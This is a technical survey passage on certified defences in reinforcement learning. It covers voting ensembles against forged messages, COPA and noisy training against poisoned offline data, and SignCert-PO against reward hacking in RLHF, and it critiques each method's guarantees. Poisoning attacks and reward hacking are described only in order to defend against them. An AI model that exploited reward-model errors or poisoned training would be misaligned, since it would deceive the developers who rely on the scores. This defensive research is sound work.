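With nine agents and k = 2, each agent receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two messages are forged, 13 pairs contain at least one forgery and the other 15 are clean. An action with 14 or more votes therefore has at least one vote from a clean pair. The agent can check this count at every step without knowing which messages are forged.

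The guarantee is weaker than a guarantee that the action stays the same. Suppose that, without an attack, 18 pairs favour going left and 10 favour going right. An attacker who controls 13 of the pairs that favour left can make right win by 23 to 5. The guarantee still holds, because 10 pairs favoured going right without the attack.

For continuous actions, the median lies between the lowest and highest clean suggestions if more than half of the sets are clean. Sun and colleagues give the example of driving at 45 mph when clean messages suggest 40 or 50. But if some sets suggest steering left around an obstacle and others right, an agent that takes the median may steer straight into it.

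A larger k lets the policy use more information but makes clean sets rarer. With k = 3 in the same team, only 20 of the 56 sets are clean, so the guarantee for continuous actions fails. For large teams, the agent can take a vote over a random sample of sets, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

For discrete actions, Sun and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the return. If the vote count passes the check at every step, the return is at least the worst that the base policy could get using any set of clean messages at each step. An average over clean episodes can't establish this bound, because an attacker may be able to force the worst action that any clean set would produce at every step. The bound is therefore most useful when clean sets nearly always produce the same action.

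Sun and colleagues tested the defence on two tasks, one with nine agents collecting food and one with ten distributors managing stock. Against attackers trained to minimise the victim's reward, ordinary agents sometimes did worse than agents that ignored all messages. Adversarial training didn't help. The ensemble's reward was about the same with one or two forged messages as with none. With three, which is more than the theory covers for k = 2, it still did better than the alternatives. In the food task, even acting on a single random pair of messages was much more robust than using all of them, although with two forged messages such a pair is free of forgeries only 54% of the time.

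### Poisoned training data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded episodes, called trajectories, without letting it interact with the environment. An attacker who contributes trajectories can teach the policy harmful behaviour. Adding noise to the deployed policy's observations does not prevent this, because the attacker has not altered those observations.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses this attack with aggregation instead of Gaussian smoothing, so it has no σ and needs no sampling. A hash function assigns each trajectory to one of, say, 50 parts, based only on the trajectory itself. COPA trains a separate policy on each part, and the 50 policies vote on every action.

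Adding or deleting a trajectory affects one part, so it changes at most one vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, since the new one may belong to a different part. K changes can move at most K votes from the leading action to the runner-up, so the action stays the same if the lead is greater than 2K. If 35 policies vote to brake and 10 to accelerate, the lead is 25, and the decision tolerates 12 changes. This guarantee has no sampling error, but it holds only if training on an unchanged part always produces the same policy.

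With 50 parts, no decision can tolerate more than 25 changes, however many trajectories there are. Using more parts raises this limit but leaves each policy with less training data.

COPA can also add up votes over several recent states. Suppose the lead was 20 in each of the previous three states and is 4 now. The current votes alone tolerate one poisoned policy. Over all four states the total lead is 64, and each poisoned policy can reduce it by at most 8, so the decision tolerates at least seven. But old votes can delay a necessary change of action, such as braking for a pedestrian. Combining votes helped in Freeway, where the best action often stays the same from one step to the next. In Breakout and a driving simulation, using only the current votes was often better.

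To find a lower bound on the return, COPA follows every action that an attacker could force with K changes, as CROP's tree search does. Suppose the votes are 30 for braking, 15 for left and 5 for right. With K = 8, the attacker can move eight votes from braking to left, which then wins by 23 to 22. Moving eight votes to right would not make it win, so the search skips that branch.

The search allows a different set of eight policies to change their votes in each state. A real attacker has to poison the same policies for the whole episode, so the true worst case may be better than the floor. The search also requires a deterministic environment and short episodes. When Liu and colleagues compared COPA with their own method, described next, COPA's search covered at most 400 of 2,000 steps in Freeway and 75 of 600 in Breakout. The highest returns it could certify were 5 in Freeway and 2 in Breakout.

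### Gaussian noise during training

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) adds Gaussian noise to the training updates. It first limits the length of each gradient to bound how much a poisoned record can change an update, and the noise partly hides this change. A record may influence many updates, each depending on the earlier ones. Differential privacy provides rules for adding up these effects, much as the adaptive theorem does for perturbations over an episode.

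One version of the method limits the influence of a single transition, the record of one step. The other limits the influence of a whole trajectory. In both, the privacy rules give two numbers, η and κ, which grow with the number of poisoned records. If the return lies between 0 and b and has mean J when the training data is clean, its mean with poisoned data is at least

e^(−η)(J − bκ).

For J = 16, b = 20, η = 0.5 and κ = 0.001, the guaranteed mean is 9.7. The bound holds for random environments and continuous actions, and it does not require a tree search. Liu and colleagues also use a second form of the privacy rules, which gave better guarantees.

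The certificate for actions comes from a vote among 50 policies trained with different noise. The table compares average results for deep Q-networks on clean data. The "tolerated" columns show the average number of poisoned records an action can withstand, taken over the steps.

| Game and method | Training noise | Clean return | Transitions tolerated | Trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
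| Freeway, noisy training | 0 | 20.1 | none certified | none certified |
| Freeway, noisy training | 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway, COPA | none | 16.4 | not applicable | 10.1 |
| Breakout, noisy training | 0 | 385.4 | none certified | none certified |
| Breakout, noisy training | 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout, COPA | none | 325.7 | not applicable | 6.6 |

At similar clean returns, noisy training tolerated nearly six times as many poisoned trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but only about 15% more in Breakout. The two papers also count changes differently, since Liu and colleagues count an altered trajectory as one change and COPA counts a replacement as two.

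The abstract reports a more dramatic gap, with the guaranteed return falling by no more than half when up to 7% of the training data is poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is about 70 of them, but 0.008% is less than a tenth of one trajectory. The two percentages therefore can't both be shares of this dataset, and their ratio is not a reliable measure of progress.

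The return guarantee has two further weaknesses. First, it applies to an average over training runs, so a particular trained policy may do worse. Second, Liu and colleagues estimate J from 500 episodes, ten for each of the 50 policies, using an inequality that assumes 500 independent samples, but episodes played by the same policy are not independent samples of the training process. At their confidence level, the sampling margin is 9 percentage points for 500 samples and 28 for 50, and the larger margin is safer if the policies differ widely. The printed formula also subtracts this margin from the distribution function, although a lower bound on the mean requires adding it. This may only be a misprint.

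### Errors in a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce responses that score well with a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. The reward model makes mistakes, and the language model may learn to exploit them (reward hacking), so that scores rise while the responses get worse.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of a certified radius to reward hacking. They perturb the weights in the reward model's last layer. The perturbation represents the reward model's own errors rather than an attack.

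For each prompt, the language model writes a group of responses, usually eight in the experiments. A response's advantage A is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error in the sign changes the response's probability in the wrong direction.

The last layer computes each score as wᵀh + b, where w is its list of weights, h is a list of features of the response, and b is a constant. The advantage is therefore wᵀ(h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature list. Changing the weights by δ changes the advantage by δᵀ(h − h̄), which is at most ‖δ‖ × ‖h − h̄‖. The sign cannot change as long as ‖δ‖ is below

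Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

This result is exact if the features stay fixed and needs no random noise. It agrees with randomized smoothing because the advantage is linear in the weights. If we added Gaussian noise to w, the advantage would keep its sign with probability Φ(Δ/σ), and the usual formula, σΦ⁻¹(p), would return Δ.

The training method, SignCert-PO, assumes that the weights may be wrong by some amount. It multiplies this amount by ‖h − h̄‖ and subtracts the product from the size of the advantage. Suppose the assumed error is 0.25. A response with A = 0.3 and ‖h − h̄‖ = 1 has a radius of 0.3, and its advantage shrinks to 0.05. A response with A = 0.6 and ‖h − h̄‖ = 3 has a radius of only 0.2, and its advantage becomes −0.15. Training then makes the second response less likely, although the reward model gave it a positive advantage.

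The method is heuristic apart from the formula for Δ and the worst-case advantage. Ono and colleagues assume that wrong signs often cause reward hacking. They choose the assumed error so that a fixed share of each batch, between 10% and 50%, has a radius smaller than that error, regardless of the reward model's actual errors. A reward model that is consistently wrong can also have a large radius. The proof doesn't guarantee that the trained language model gives better responses.

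The radius is not a safe bound for errors elsewhere in the reward model either. Ono and colleagues prove that it is never smaller than the approximate radius for changes to all the parameters, so it may overstate robustness to such changes. It did predict which signs stayed the same under random changes to the whole model, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but random changes are a weaker test than worst-case ones.

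In the experiments, a stronger "gold" model represented human judgement. It labelled the data used to train the reward model, then judged how often the language model's responses beat reference responses. The table compares these win rates with those of Dr.GRPO (the same training method without the correction) and the best of three other methods for reducing reward hacking.

| Task and language model | Dr.GRPO | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
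|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, though its lead was sometimes smaller than the variation between runs. It took about as long per training step as Dr.GRPO. A separate judge, Gemma 3 27B, ranked the methods in the same order for Pythia 1B, but gave SignCert-PO a win rate of only 43.7%.

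The large gain for Pythia 1B depends partly on when training stops. Dr.GRPO reached 55.8% before reward hacking set in, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. Avoiding the later collapse is valuable because developers without a gold model wouldn't know when to stop. But Ono and colleagues used the gold model's results on the evaluation prompts to choose every method's settings, including the assumed error, and those developers wouldn't have these results either. SignCert-PO still needs the usual penalty for moving too far from the original language model. With a very small penalty, response quality collapsed under both methods.
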